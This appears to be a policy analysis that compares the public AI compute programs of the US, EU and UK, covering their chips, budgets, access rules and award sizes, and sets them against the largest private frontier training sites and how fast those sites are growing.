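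A government has a practical reason to accept this risk, since it can rent cloud capacity quickly and stop when demand falls, whereas a supercomputer takes years to buy and then ages. Etchemendy's point about obsolescence was reasonable. But the more of the twentyfold expansion Britain gets from the cloud, the less it can cite its own machines to answer the critics.

### Whose chips?

Publicly owned machines still need chips, and Isambard-AI in Bristol and JUPITER, a large EU-backed supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, both use Nvidia's. Researchers on these machines usually write their code with CUDA, Nvidia's software for its GPUs, and moving that work to another company's chips can take a lot of effort. These public programs therefore still depend on Nvidia, even though owning their machines has freed them from cloud companies.

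Depending on Nvidia is a different problem from depending on a hyperscaler. Nvidia is best known for selling chips to the companies that build frontier models, and those companies' models don't improve when a research council buys chips too. Nvidia's dominance still keeps prices high for everyone, including newcomers. It kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales in its latest quarter after the direct cost of its products. But a public machine full of Nvidia chips could reduce concentration among model developers while adding slightly to concentration among chipmakers.

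Britain has shown that a public buyer can change suppliers. Cambridge's Dawn supercomputer used Intel chips, but Zenith, the machine that expands it, uses AMD's. The upgrade cost about $49 million and was due to increase the system's computing power sixfold, according to Techzine's *DAWN supercomputer gets upgrade and swaps Intel for AMD*. The new processors are AMD's MI355X, installed by Dell, according to Computer Weekly. In August 2026, the government added AMD to the partner list in *AI Research Resource* (2025), which also includes Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia.

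This is good evidence against the claim that governments have no choice but Nvidia, at least for a machine of Zenith's size. But Intel and AMD are established companies too, and a new supplier can gain influence of its own. AMD has followed the Cambridge deployment with a joint AI laboratory with Dell and the university. The laboratory may well produce good research, but it also involves the kind of closeness between companies and academics that worried the critics in 2021.

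In June 2026, the British government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* announced £750 million for a new AI supercomputer, including £400 million for next-generation chips. Of that, £150 million was for an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product not yet on the market if it meets an agreed specification. Three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, then received contracts worth £146.8 million, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026).

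A public order can matter a great deal to chip companies the size of Fractile and OLIX, which had raised a little over £320 million between them by June. Few private customers would commit to untested chips, and a working installation in a national supercomputer could persuade others to buy. If public compute is going to reduce concentration anywhere in the supply chain, the chip market seems a more promising place than frontier model development.

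But the advance commitment is for inference chips, which run models after training. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a call for a site to host the machine, includes a central "spine" from an established vendor for general-purpose AI computing. The remaining £350 million covers that hardware and the data center. The first part of the system is due in early 2028 and the rest in the 2029–30 financial year. Even if the British chips work well, researchers who want to train a large model on the machine will probably still depend on an established supplier.

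The EU's own processors are further from solving the problem. The EU has supported Rhea, a chip designed by the French company SiPearl and intended for part of JUPITER, through the European Processor Initiative. Rhea is a general-purpose processor, which runs ordinary programs and coordinates other chips, so it does not replace the Nvidia GPUs that do most of the machine's AI work. The project may build expertise that Europe later uses to design an AI chip, but for now it addresses a different concern, dependence on foreign processors in general.

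The remaining reply is that public orders are too small to strengthen any supplier. If Nvidia received the entire £350 million for established hardware and the data center, about $480 million, that would be less than half of one percent of its data center sales in a single quarter. Britain's planned cloud contract is smaller still and runs for almost three years. This is a convincing answer to AI Now Institute and Data & Society on revenue, but it does not address the worry about dependence, because a customer may be unable to do without a supplier even if it provides little of that supplier's revenue.

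Supporters who reply that public orders are a tiny share of Nvidia's revenue concede much of the argument about scale, because programs that buy so little compute can't support a rival to the leading developers. A program large enough to do that would have to become one of the industry's major customers, which would make it much harder to dismiss the objection that it enriches dominant suppliers.

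## How large the US, EU and UK programs are and how they share out time

All three programs are small compared with the chip industry's biggest customers. The EU has the most chips, both installed and on order. The UK has fewer, but most of them are modern and sit in a single machine. The US, home to most of the leading AI companies, has the smallest dedicated budget and mainly lends out time on supercomputers it bought for general scientific use.

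A research team or startup gets only a small share of these totals. It cares how many GPU-hours it can win and how soon it can use them, which depend on both the machine and the rules for dividing its time.

### The United States

The American pilot started with 3.77 × 10^18 FLOP per second of computing capacity, according to CSET's 2024 estimate, the most detailed account. CSET multiplied the number of processors in each machine by their speed, after converting every speed to the same 16-bit number format. One supercomputer, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, supplied about 87.5% of the total. The next two, Frontera and Delta, supplied about 4.5% and 4%.

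Only a small part of this capacity went to the pilot. CSET multiplied the speed of one GPU or one node (a single server within a supercomputer) by the hours set aside for AI projects and got 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. All the machines together could do that much computation in about 850,000 seconds, so the pilot's projects received the equivalent of just under ten days on all of them. Many of the machines were already close to full with other research. The true share was somewhat larger, because CSET left out 750,000 of the 3.3 million hours awarded, which nobody had yet assigned to a particular machine.

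Summit was available to the NAIRR pilot, which opened in January 2024, only because Oak Ridge had postponed the machine's retirement. The laboratory had planned to switch it off after five years but kept it for 2024 because it was still the fourth-fastest supercomputer in the country and many scientists wanted to use it, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Summit's bonus year of scientific achievement* (2024). Summit had 27,648 Nvidia GPUs, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Oak Ridge National Laboratory to retire Summit supercomputer in November 2024*, but it dated from 2018, and each GPU had roughly an eighth of an H100's peak speed. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2024) set the shutdown for November 15, so the pilot lost seven-eighths of its original computing power in its tenth month. The rest of the original resources came to about 480 H100-equivalents, counting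 each H100 as 990 trillion FLOP per second.

NSF has since brought in newer machines. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the federally funded machines open to applicants in January 2026. Together they had about 3,500 GPUs, of which 1,360 were H100s or GH200s. A GH200 joins a GPU of the H100's generation to an ordinary processor and counts as one H100 here. Most of the other GPUs were older. At peak speed, the listed machines come to about 1,800 H100-equivalents, excluding several hundred specialised AI chips, compared with 3,800 for the original machines. Two years after it opened, the pilot had roughly half its original processing speed, although newer chips have more memory and are easier to use for AI.

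Summit's closure reduced capacity for large jobs by more than that. Summit accepted only projects that needed at least 20% of the system, so its smallest NAIRR jobs had the processing speed of about 670 H100s. The largest machine on the January 2026 list, Vista in Texas, has 608 GH200s in total. CSET estimated that Summit, running at full speed and doing nothing else, could have trained GPT-4 in 73 days, while each of the pilot's other machines would have needed several years. Summit was the only machine in the pilot that roughly met the task force's aim of "capability", and it was available only briefly before it closed.

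Donated computing has also been unsteady. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed Nvidia's cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as "on pause". Researchers may have used up the credits these companies pledged. Microsoft's cloud, IBM and Voltage Park were still open to applicants. Voltage Park promised a million GPU-hours in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025), enough to run 114 GPUs for a year.

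Meanwhile the number of users kept growing. The pilot served over 400 research teams and educators in its first 18 months and more than 600 research teams in its first two years, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. By September 2026, NSF counted over 800 research projects. The San Diego Supercomputer Center counted about 900 that month, but it included educators as well as research teams.

Congress gave the NAIRR pilot $30 million for fiscal year 2026, which ended that September (University of Colorado, *Overview of the Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development*, 2026). A Senate committee had proposed the same amount in July 2025 (Council of Graduate Schools, *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary*, 2025), and the spending bill became law on January 23, 2026 (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 119–74*, 2026). The NAIRR Task Force had asked for $2.6 billion over six years,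 about 14 times as much per year.

The government spends more than the $30 million, because other budgets paid for most of the machines. Still, the $30 million is less than 5% of the $655 million that NSF requested for all its AI work that year in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) asks for the same $655 million for AI, but in a total budget 44% smaller than the one Congress had just approved.

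Two newer commitments are larger, but neither pays for chips. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026). Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to turn the pilot into a permanent service by running an operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The operations center will build a single web portal, train users and coordinate the organizations that supply computing. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) bars it from spending the money on acquiring or running the hardware that researchers use, and from holding competitions to fund new machines.

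Those machines will have to come from elsewhere, and one likely source is the NSF Leadership-Class Computing Facility, which the Texas center leads. Its director, Dan Stanzione, expects it to provide the computing NAIRR users will need for large projects.

NSF's other commitment is a $100 million program of regional hubs, open to applicants since July 2026. *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026) describes awards of $4 million to $12 million over five years to about ten groups of universities and their partners. NSF will pay for technical staff, coordination and training, but the groups must raise the money for chips, cloud services, data and software from states, companies, universities and charities. The first proposals were due on November 4, 2026.

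Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, argued in NSF's announcement that pooled regional money could buy computing on a scale no federal program could achieve alone. That may be true in states with large budgets or rich universities. But applicants must show that they already have the computing or are acquiring it, so a region that cannot raise the money will get no hub, however much its researchers need one. NSF also expects to give larger awards to hubs with more resources. Applicants must explain how they will serve smaller institutions and community colleges, which should spread access within the regions that get hubs.

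### The European Union

The EU buys its supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body in Luxembourg that pools money from the EU and participating countries. In January 2026, EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* counted 30,324 GPUs in eight operating systems. Another 27,104 were due soon in three more systems: JUPITER in Germany, Daedalus in Greece and Arrhenius in Sweden.

The installed chips and those on the way are too different to add together as 57,000 GPUs. The installed ones include newer H100s and H200s, but also the older AMD MI250X and Nvidia A100, which has about a third of an H100's peak speed. If all 30,324 were A100s, they would equal about 9,600 H100s. Their real total is higher, but probably well below 30,000 H100s. The chips on the way are all GH200s, so they count as about 27,000 H100s.

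EuroHPC's own speed figures show the same pattern. On a standard test for scientific computing, the installed machines reach about 0.9 exaflops (one exaflop is 10^18 operations per second), and the three new ones were due to raise the total to about 2. The new machines would provide more than half of the combined speed with fewer chips.

The number of AI factories says even less about capacity. EuroHPC JU had selected 19 factories by January 2026, along with 13 "antennas", national offices that give users remote access to a factory's supercomputer without having a new one of their own. The factories were at very different stages:

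- Six were temporarily offering time on existing supercomputers, including Leonardo in Italy, LUMI in Finland and MareNostrum 5 in Spain, until their new AI systems arrived.
- Three were waiting for large machines that EuroHPC had already planned. JUPITER was about to enter production, Daedalus was under installation, and officials were still procuring Alice Recoque in France.
- Ten had new systems in preparation or procurement, including both Polish sites.

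So fewer than a third of the factories had a supercomputer in regular service, and the six that did were using stopgaps.

Some of the missing capacity has since arrived. By November 2026, JUPITER ranked fifth on the TOP500 list of the world's most powerful supercomputers, the highest of any EuroHPC machine, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). LISA, an upgrade to Leonardo, had entered the list for the first time. Alice Recoque is due in 2027. The TOP500 covers only machines whose owners submit results, and it tests scientific computing rather than AI training, so JUPITER may not be the fifth-largest AI cluster.

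The EU's money is also easy to count twice because the reported totals overlap. EuroHPC's January 2026 figures show about €1.23 billion budgeted for buying supercomputers, of which the EU was to pay €578 million. This excludes electricity and staff. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories*, an undated presentation, puts the sum "mobilised" for the factories and antennas at €2.6 billion, with plans for 15 new AI supercomputers and one major upgrade. A third total, about €10 billion, covers all investment in supercomputing and AI factories from 2021 to 2027. Only the smallest total, €1.23 billion, is a budget for identified machines. Even that is about 41 times what Congress gave the NAIRR pilot for fiscal 2026, without adjusting for exchange rates or the years it covers.

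### Britain

Most of Britain's public AI capacity is in Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 GH200 superchips. It went from funding to full operation in under two years, while supercomputers of its size typically take three to five, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. The full system opened in mid-2025 and ranked 11th in the world that November. It has more processing speed than the entire original NAIRR pilot, though it has less than a fifth as many GPUs.

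Isambard-AI's margin over the pilot is smaller than it appears from the advertised figures. The University of Bristol rates Isambard-AI at over 21 exaflops of "AI performance", more than five times CSET's 3.77 exaflops for the pilot. But 21 exaflops is about 3,850 trillion operations per second per chip, nearly four times the H100's 990 trillion. The higher rate matches Nvidia's peak for 8-bit numbers, which take less work than 16-bit ones, combined with a shortcut that skips zeros. In the 16-bit format that CSET used, Isambard-AI reaches about 5.4 exaflops, or 1.4 times the pilot's total.

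Cambridge's Dawn is smaller, with 1,024 Intel GPUs. In January 2026 the government announced a sixfold upgrade costing £36 million (about $49 million), with deployment due to begin that spring, according to techUK's *UK AI Innovation boost as government invests £36m* (2026). The upgrade alone costs more than Congress gave the entire NAIRR pilot for the year.

The UK government will have invested about £350 million in the Isambard-AI and Dawn clusters by 2030, according to its guide to the AI Research Resource. It has committed another £1 billion to expanding the resource at least twentyfold by 2030, as it promised in January 2025. It also plans a £750 million national supercomputer in Edinburgh. This is separate from the £750 million AI supercomputer announced in June 2026, which did not yet have a site.

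The guide does not define the baseline capacity that Britain will multiply by twenty, and the size of the target depends heavily on it. If the baseline is the finished Isambard-AI, the target is about 109,000 H100-equivalents, plus twenty times whatever Dawn contributes. But in January 2025 only the first phase of Isambard-AI was running, and the second was either being installed or not yet installed. If the government measures from the machines in use at that time, the completion of Isambard-AI has already provided part of the increase, and the 2030 target is far lower. Nobody can judge whether Britain has kept the promise until ministers give a figure for the baseline.

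| Program | Chips installed | Capacity on order or planned | Money for computing | Other commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | About 3,500 GPUs on federally funded machines, 1,360 of them H100s or GH200s (January 2026) | Regional hubs to buy their own computing (call opened July 2026) | $30 million for the pilot, fiscal 2026 | $35 million operations center (September 2026) and $100 million for hubs (July 2026), neither for hardware |
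| AI factories (EU) | 30,324 GPUs of mixed ages across EuroHPC (January 2026) | 27,104 GH200s (January 2026), some since installed; Alice Recoque due in 2027 | €1.23 billion to buy machines (January 2026) | About €10 billion for supercomputing and AI factories, 2021–2027 |
| AIRR (UK) | 5,448 GH200s in Isambard-AI and 1,024 Intel GPUs in Dawn (June 2026) | Sixfold upgrade of Dawn (announced January 2026) | About £350 million for the two clusters by 2030 | Extra £1 billion toward a twentyfold expansion by 2030 (promised January 2025) |

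### Who can apply, and for how much

Britain has the clearest rules on the size of awards. The UK government describes three routes, all of which require projects to take place in the UK and aim to benefit the country. Gateway is for researchers, companies and other organizations that want to test their code or have never used an AI supercomputer. Rapid Access is for small and medium-sized organizations with a product they have not yet launched. Innovator is for larger teams and partnerships, who can win between 50,000 and 150,000 GPU-hours.

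| Route | Largest award | Time limit | GPUs it keeps running throughout | Equivalent time on all of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 10,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | 4 or 5 | Under 2 hours |
| Rapid Access | 20,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | 9 | Under 4 hours |
| Innovator | 150,000 GPU-hours | 6 months | 34 | About 28 hours |

A project that needs 30,000 GPU-hours falls between Rapid Access and Innovator. The gap widened on January 16, 2026, when the Innovator call closed. In June, the two smaller routes were the only ones in the guide without a closing date. According to the guide, others for larger projects would follow.

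Companies backed by the Sovereign AI Unit have a separate route, with dedicated access to Isambard-AI and help from Bristol's engineers. Startups that applied to the unit requested an average of about 330,000 GPU-hours, more than twice the largest Innovator award. This route therefore comes closest to supporting new model builders, but the unit acts as an investor and selects companies for their prospects. University groups that need as much compute have no equivalent route.

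NAIRR has no standard award, so applicants calculate how much computing they need and write a proposal of up to three pages. At least two reviewers assess each proposal, and a committee then matches successful ones to machines, sometimes giving less than the applicant requested. Applicants learn the result within three months and must use their computing time within twelve months. All users must work through an eligible organization based in the United States. Commercial organizations may qualify, but recipients must make their research products openly available, which suits a university much better than a startup whose main asset is its model.

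Reviewers also consider the team's experience, and Dahan and colleagues warn applicants to show that they have worked at a similar scale. This keeps badly prepared jobs off scarce machines, but it favors people who already had access to large ones. NSF has partly addressed this with start-up awards, which are for new projects rather than new companies. These awards last up to three months, use a single machine and take no more than two weeks to review. Newcomers can use them to collect the test results that a larger application needs.

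The matching committee includes representatives of every organization that provides computing, and several of these are AI companies. A researcher who wants to investigate one of those companies' models might reasonably not want the company to see the plan in advance. NAIRR applicants who request only government-funded machines can ask to be hidden from nongovernment partners, but they then give up the donated computing, including credits for some of the models that outsiders most want to study.

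The EU has separate access routes for scientists and companies. Scientists with AI projects can apply for a fixed twelve-month allocation, which EuroHPC grants first come, first served after about a month of peer review. Companies choose between "playground", "fast lane" and "large scale" access, and EuroHPC gives priority to startups and other small firms. The fast lane is capped at 50,000 GPU-hours, a third of Britain's largest Innovator award, so larger industrial projects have to use large-scale access.

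Researchers can also apply through EuroHPC's older routes for general supercomputing. These can provide far more computing time, but reviews take four months for regular projects and six for those of "extreme scale". A climate scientist can probably plan around a six-month review, but an AI team may find that others have released a better model before it starts training its own.

### What each project gets from a shared machine

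Isambard-AI could supply at most 47.7 million GPU-hours in a year if every chip ran without a break. That would cover about 4,800 of the largest Gateway awards or 318 of the largest Innovator awards. Startups requested 67 million GPU-hours from Sovereign AI in three months, which is more than this yearly maximum. The actual supply is smaller because machines need maintenance and part of Isambard-AI is reserved for the AI Security Institute.

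The American machines are spread more thinly. The pilot supported 800 projects over about two years and eight months, or roughly 300 at a time if each lasted a year. Split evenly, the 3,500 GPUs on the January 2026 list would give each project about 12, including four or five H100s or GH200s. This estimate is generous because it ignores classes and everyone who uses the same machines through NSF's other programs. It also treats all projects as equal, when some need hundreds of GPUs and others only a few hours on one.

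Average awards look larger in Europe. By January 2026, EuroHPC had granted 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects since its machines opened in December 2021, or about 62,000 each. Its GPU nodes have about four GPUs, so the average would be about 240,000 GPU-hours if every project had used only those nodes. But two-thirds of EuroHPC's nodes have no GPUs, and many of its projects are scientific simulations that may not involve AI, so the average AI project has probably received much less.

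Small awards suit much of the work the programs support. A single Gateway award would cover most of the estimated range of 6,000 to 12,000 GPU-hours for training RETFound, the eye-disease model. In Dahan and colleagues' example for teachers, a class of 150 students needs 3,000 GPU-hours for its final projects. A program that divides its computing time into small awards can help hundreds of such users, and a failed project wastes little of that time.

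Dividing computing time into small awards prevents anyone from attempting a large model, however many chips the program owns. If Britain expanded its capacity twentyfold and kept the same three routes, it could support twenty times as many projects, but the largest award would still be 150,000 GPU-hours. New chips would do more work per hour, so each award would provide more computing, but the private clusters would be using new chips too.

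Britain could also support a much larger project without buying more chips, by giving it all of Isambard-AI for three months. That would be about 12 million GPU-hours, 80 times the largest Innovator award. But the program would have to turn away everyone else during those months, including up to 1,200 teams with Gateway awards. It already has more applicants than it can serve, so this would be a harder choice than asking for a bigger machine.

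## How public machines compare with frontier training clusters

A training run using all of Isambard-AI for three months could perform about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly less than OpenAI used for GPT-4. The largest private AI site could do the same work in about eight hours. It is about 270 times as fast as Isambard-AI, roughly 60 times as fast as JUPITER, and 26 to 40 times as fast as all the GPUs combined that EuroHPC had running or on the way in January 2026.

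None of the three programs has a machine that could match a frontier training cluster. The gap is smaller for a program that aims only to trail the frontier, because companies rarely devote a whole site to one training run and reproducing an older result takes less compute every year.

### The largest private sites

The most detailed public data come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used for AI. Its researchers find data centers through news reports, permits, company documents and satellite images. If the owner has not disclosed its chips, they count the cooling units outside the buildings and use the count to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. They then infer how many chips of the owner's usual type that power would run, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains.

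The newest count by Epoch AI covers 99 sites. A site here is a group of buildings, usually within 10 kilometers of each other, that share a hardware owner or operator. These five have the most computing capacity:

| Site | Chip owner | H100-equivalents | Power for computing hardware | Multiple of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 271 |
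| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 187 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 150 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW | 141 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW | 141 |

Epoch AI's rankings differ on which site is largest because construction moves quickly. On November 6, 2026, its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put New Carlisle first and Colossus 2, with 946 megawatts, second. Epoch AI's newer count adds 300 megawatts to Colossus 2 and ranks it first. When Colossus 2 was still second by power, Epoch AI had already credited it with 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, more computing capacity than New Carlisle. Its Nvidia chips provide about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 790 at New Carlisle.

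These figures are estimates. For sites that set a record, Epoch AI expects its figures to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value for computing capacity, and 1.4 for power, 80% of the time. Colossus 2's capacity is therefore likely between about 1.1 and 1.9 million H100-equivalents, or 210 to 350 times that of Isambard-AI. The lower end is fairly secure because, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceX's stock-market filing describes at least 440,000 chips, each equal to about 2.5 H100s. This accounts for the earlier figure of 1,112,000.

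These figures all describe capacity that Epoch AI believes is already operating. Planned capacity is much larger but less certain. In August 2026, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1,824,000 H100-equivalents and 1,531 megawatts in early 2027. In June, it had projected 3.5 million H100-equivalents at a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, by November 2027, and 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion site by January 2028. It warned that new sites are more likely to open late than early.

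Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, each of which counts as one H100. In January, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking was expecting 27,104 GH200s for JUPITER, Daedalus and Arrhenius combined. It lists 1,528 of these chips in Arrhenius, which leaves at most 25,576 for JUPITER. Colossus 2 is therefore at least 58 times as large as JUPITER, which ranks fifth on the TOP500.

In January, EuroHPC had 57,428 GPUs installed or on the way. If every one were as fast as an H100, Colossus 2 would have 26 times EuroHPC's total processing speed. If all the installed GPUs were older A100s, it would have about 40 times as much. The true ratio lies in between, though upgrades since January will have lowered it a little. Colossus 2 is about 820 times as large as the federally funded NAIRR machines, which total about 1,800 H100-equivalents.

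The difference in electrical power is similar. The data center that houses MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona has a total power capacity of 20 megawatts, while the computing hardware alone at Colossus 2 can draw more than 60 times that.

### From chips to training runs

To find out what a machine could train, multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, by the share of that speed that a real training run achieves, and by the length of the run. Engineers call the achieved share utilisation. The example here assumes 40%, which is kinder to every machine than the 30% that Sastry and colleagues use. For Isambard-AI the calculation is:

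- 5,448 chips × 990 trillion FLOP per second × 0.4 = about 2.16 × 10^18 FLOP per second
- 2.16 × 10^18 × 86,400 seconds = about 1.86 × 10^23 FLOP per day
- 10^25 ÷ (1.86 × 10^23) = about 54 days
- 10^26 ÷ (1.86 × 10^23) = about 536 days

Both totals are legal thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and President Biden's rescinded order set its reporting threshold at 10^26. The table also includes 5 × 10^26, Epoch AI's figure for the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4.

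| Machine | H100-equivalents | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vista (largest on the January 2026 NAIRR list) | 608 | 16 months | 13 years | 66 years |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 54 days | 536 days | 7 years |
| JUPITER | 25,576 at most | 11 days | 114 days | 19 months |
| A site of one million H100-equivalents | 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 15 days |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 5 hours | 2 days | 10 days |

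The figures in every row are for one project using the whole machine with no breakdowns. At 30% utilisation, Isambard-AI would need 72 days for 10^25 FLOP and about two years for 10^26. The very large sites would probably lose more performance to faults and communication between chips, so the table somewhat overstates what they can do.

Training times also depend on the number format. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers assumed here. Using 8-bit numbers could halve the times for Isambard-AI and JUPITER, but it would also halve them for Colossus 2. Machines with A100s would fall further behind, because those chips have no 8-bit floating-point mode.

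The same method converts awards into training runs. At 40% utilisation, one GPU-hour on an H100 provides about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, so an award of one million GPU-hours provides about 1.4 × 10^24. The largest award on Britain's Innovator route, 150,000 GPU-hours, provides about 2.1 × 10^23. A list of large models from Epoch AI, which runs to about mid-2025, shows how far these awards would go:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | One-million-hour awards needed |
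|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 15 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10^25 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 105 |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 323 |

Epoch AI rates its estimate for Grok-3 as high-precision and its estimate for Claude Opus 4 as speculative. When it has no information about the hardware, it often estimates from a model's test scores, which misses the true figure by a factor of 2.2 on average. Even if the estimate for Claude Opus 4 were too high by that factor, training the model would still take about 48 of the one-million-hour awards.

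The more serious problem is that public machines fall behind as frontier training runs grow. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Companies publish little about how much compute their newest models take, so outsiders can't say how large the biggest run of 2026 was. If growth continued at that pace after Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, the largest run a year later would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. A run that size would take 50 days on Colossus 2 and nearly 37 years on Isambard-AI.

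A model trained with 10^26 FLOP is no longer unusual. Epoch AI identifies Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above that level and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. A British team that spent 536 days training one would finish far behind the frontier, because at fivefold annual growth, frontier training compute would increase about elevenfold in that time.

Long training runs also become a poor use of the machine, because a team that waits a year can start with better algorithms and faster chips and may overtake one that began earlier. Epoch AI uses this trade-off to estimate the longest training run worth attempting, and suggests that the trend toward longer runs could end around 2027. For a public program, it is therefore more useful to measure what a machine can do in about three months than what it could do eventually.

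In 90 days, Isambard-AI could reach 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly less than GPT-4's training compute. JUPITER could reach up to 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP in the same time, more than the estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. xAI trained Grok-3, released that same month, with about six times JUPITER's 90-day maximum.

### How fast the gap is growing

The size of the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it would grow about 380-fold in five years. Britain has promised to expand its AI Research Resource twentyfold over a similar period.

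In January 2025, when British ministers made the promise, the largest site on Epoch AI's list was SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 now has nearly 15 times that many. In less than two years, the capacity of the largest private site has achieved most of the growth that Britain planned over five years.

The British target looks even more modest when measured in chips. It comes to at most about 109,000 H100-equivalents plus Dawn's share, while Colossus 1 reached 100,000 in September 2024. By 2030, Britain would have about as much public AI computing across several machines and cloud providers as one company had at a single site more than five years earlier.

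The 380-fold figure is extrapolated from only ten past records and is probably too high. When Epoch AI varied its estimates at random to allow for measurement error, the annual growth rate mostly fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold, or 64-fold to about 3,450-fold over five years. Electricity is a more practical reason for doubt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power record for a single site doubles every ten months. At that rate, a site the size of Colossus 2 would grow to about 80,000 megawatts in five years, five times what all 99 sites on the list combined can draw today.

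Epoch AI has checked known construction projects only into 2028. It expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, followed by a return to the trend. Britain could regain some ground if frontier growth slowed. To meet its target in three years, starting from Isambard-AI today, Britain's public compute would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year, which is faster than the bottom of Epoch AI's range for frontier growth. But the slowest rate in that range, sustained from 2025 to 2030, would still produce more than three times the expansion that Britain promised.

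Britain plans to expand its public computing capacity about 1.8-fold a year. Public-sector AI computing has grown at the same rate worldwide since 2019, according to Epoch AI, while private computing has grown 2.7-fold a year.

### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

Epoch AI finds that companies' share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. In 2019, government and university laboratories ran many of the leading machines, including Summit. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues report in *GPU Clusters* that by May 2025 the largest known public AI supercomputer, El Capitan in California, had less than a quarter of the performance of Colossus.

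The remaining 20% overstates what researchers and startups can use. El Capitan, for example, belongs to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and mainly supports the US nuclear weapons program. The database behind this estimate also covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Pilz and colleagues think it is broadly representative, but they drew partly on public rankings such as the TOP500, where government machines are much easier to find than corporate ones.

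Estimates based on chip sales suggest a far smaller public share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's operating AI compute at about 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Isambard-AI, the federally funded NAIRR machines and EuroHPC's entire fleet total about 65,000, or 0.4% of that, if every EuroHPC GPU is generously counted as an H100. Some of the EuroHPC chips were not yet running.

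Ownership among companies is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This figure also comes from chip sales, so it is not a subset of the 80%.

The companies that own chips are often not the ones that train leading models on them. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and that both rented almost all of them. The ranges are wide (1.25 to 2.2 million for OpenAI), but both developers clearly own very little hardware. Anthropic rents capacity at Colossus 2 from SpaceXAI, a direct competitor.

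A newcomer can rent GPUs instead of owning a giant data center, so public compute programs can help by giving it GPU-hours it would otherwise have to pay for. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that GPU-hour prices had risen by about 30% that year, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much.

Use of compute is also less concentrated than ownership, at least for now. The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and other kinds of AI. But OpenAI and Anthropic are growing faster than the industry. In an illustration that Epoch AI itself calls naive, the two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute, quadruple their own each year while the total triples, and hold about 80% within five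 years. If use moved even partly in that direction, newcomers would struggle to rent chips at prices they could afford.

National comparisons can mislead. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes Britain, Germany and Japan as marginal in AI supercomputing, but notes that customers can use many AI supercomputers remotely through the cloud. A British startup can rent chips in Texas, and Britain's planned cloud contract may well pay for some chips abroad.

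### What the ratios leave out

The ratio of 271 compares a whole site with a whole machine, but a site may not be a single training cluster. Its owner can divide it among customers or run many jobs at once, and may not have linked all its buildings closely enough to train one model across them. Colossus 2, for example, has at least three users.

Much of this compute also serves customers. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to run models for roughly a billion users and the other half for research and development. Epoch AI found that most of the research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

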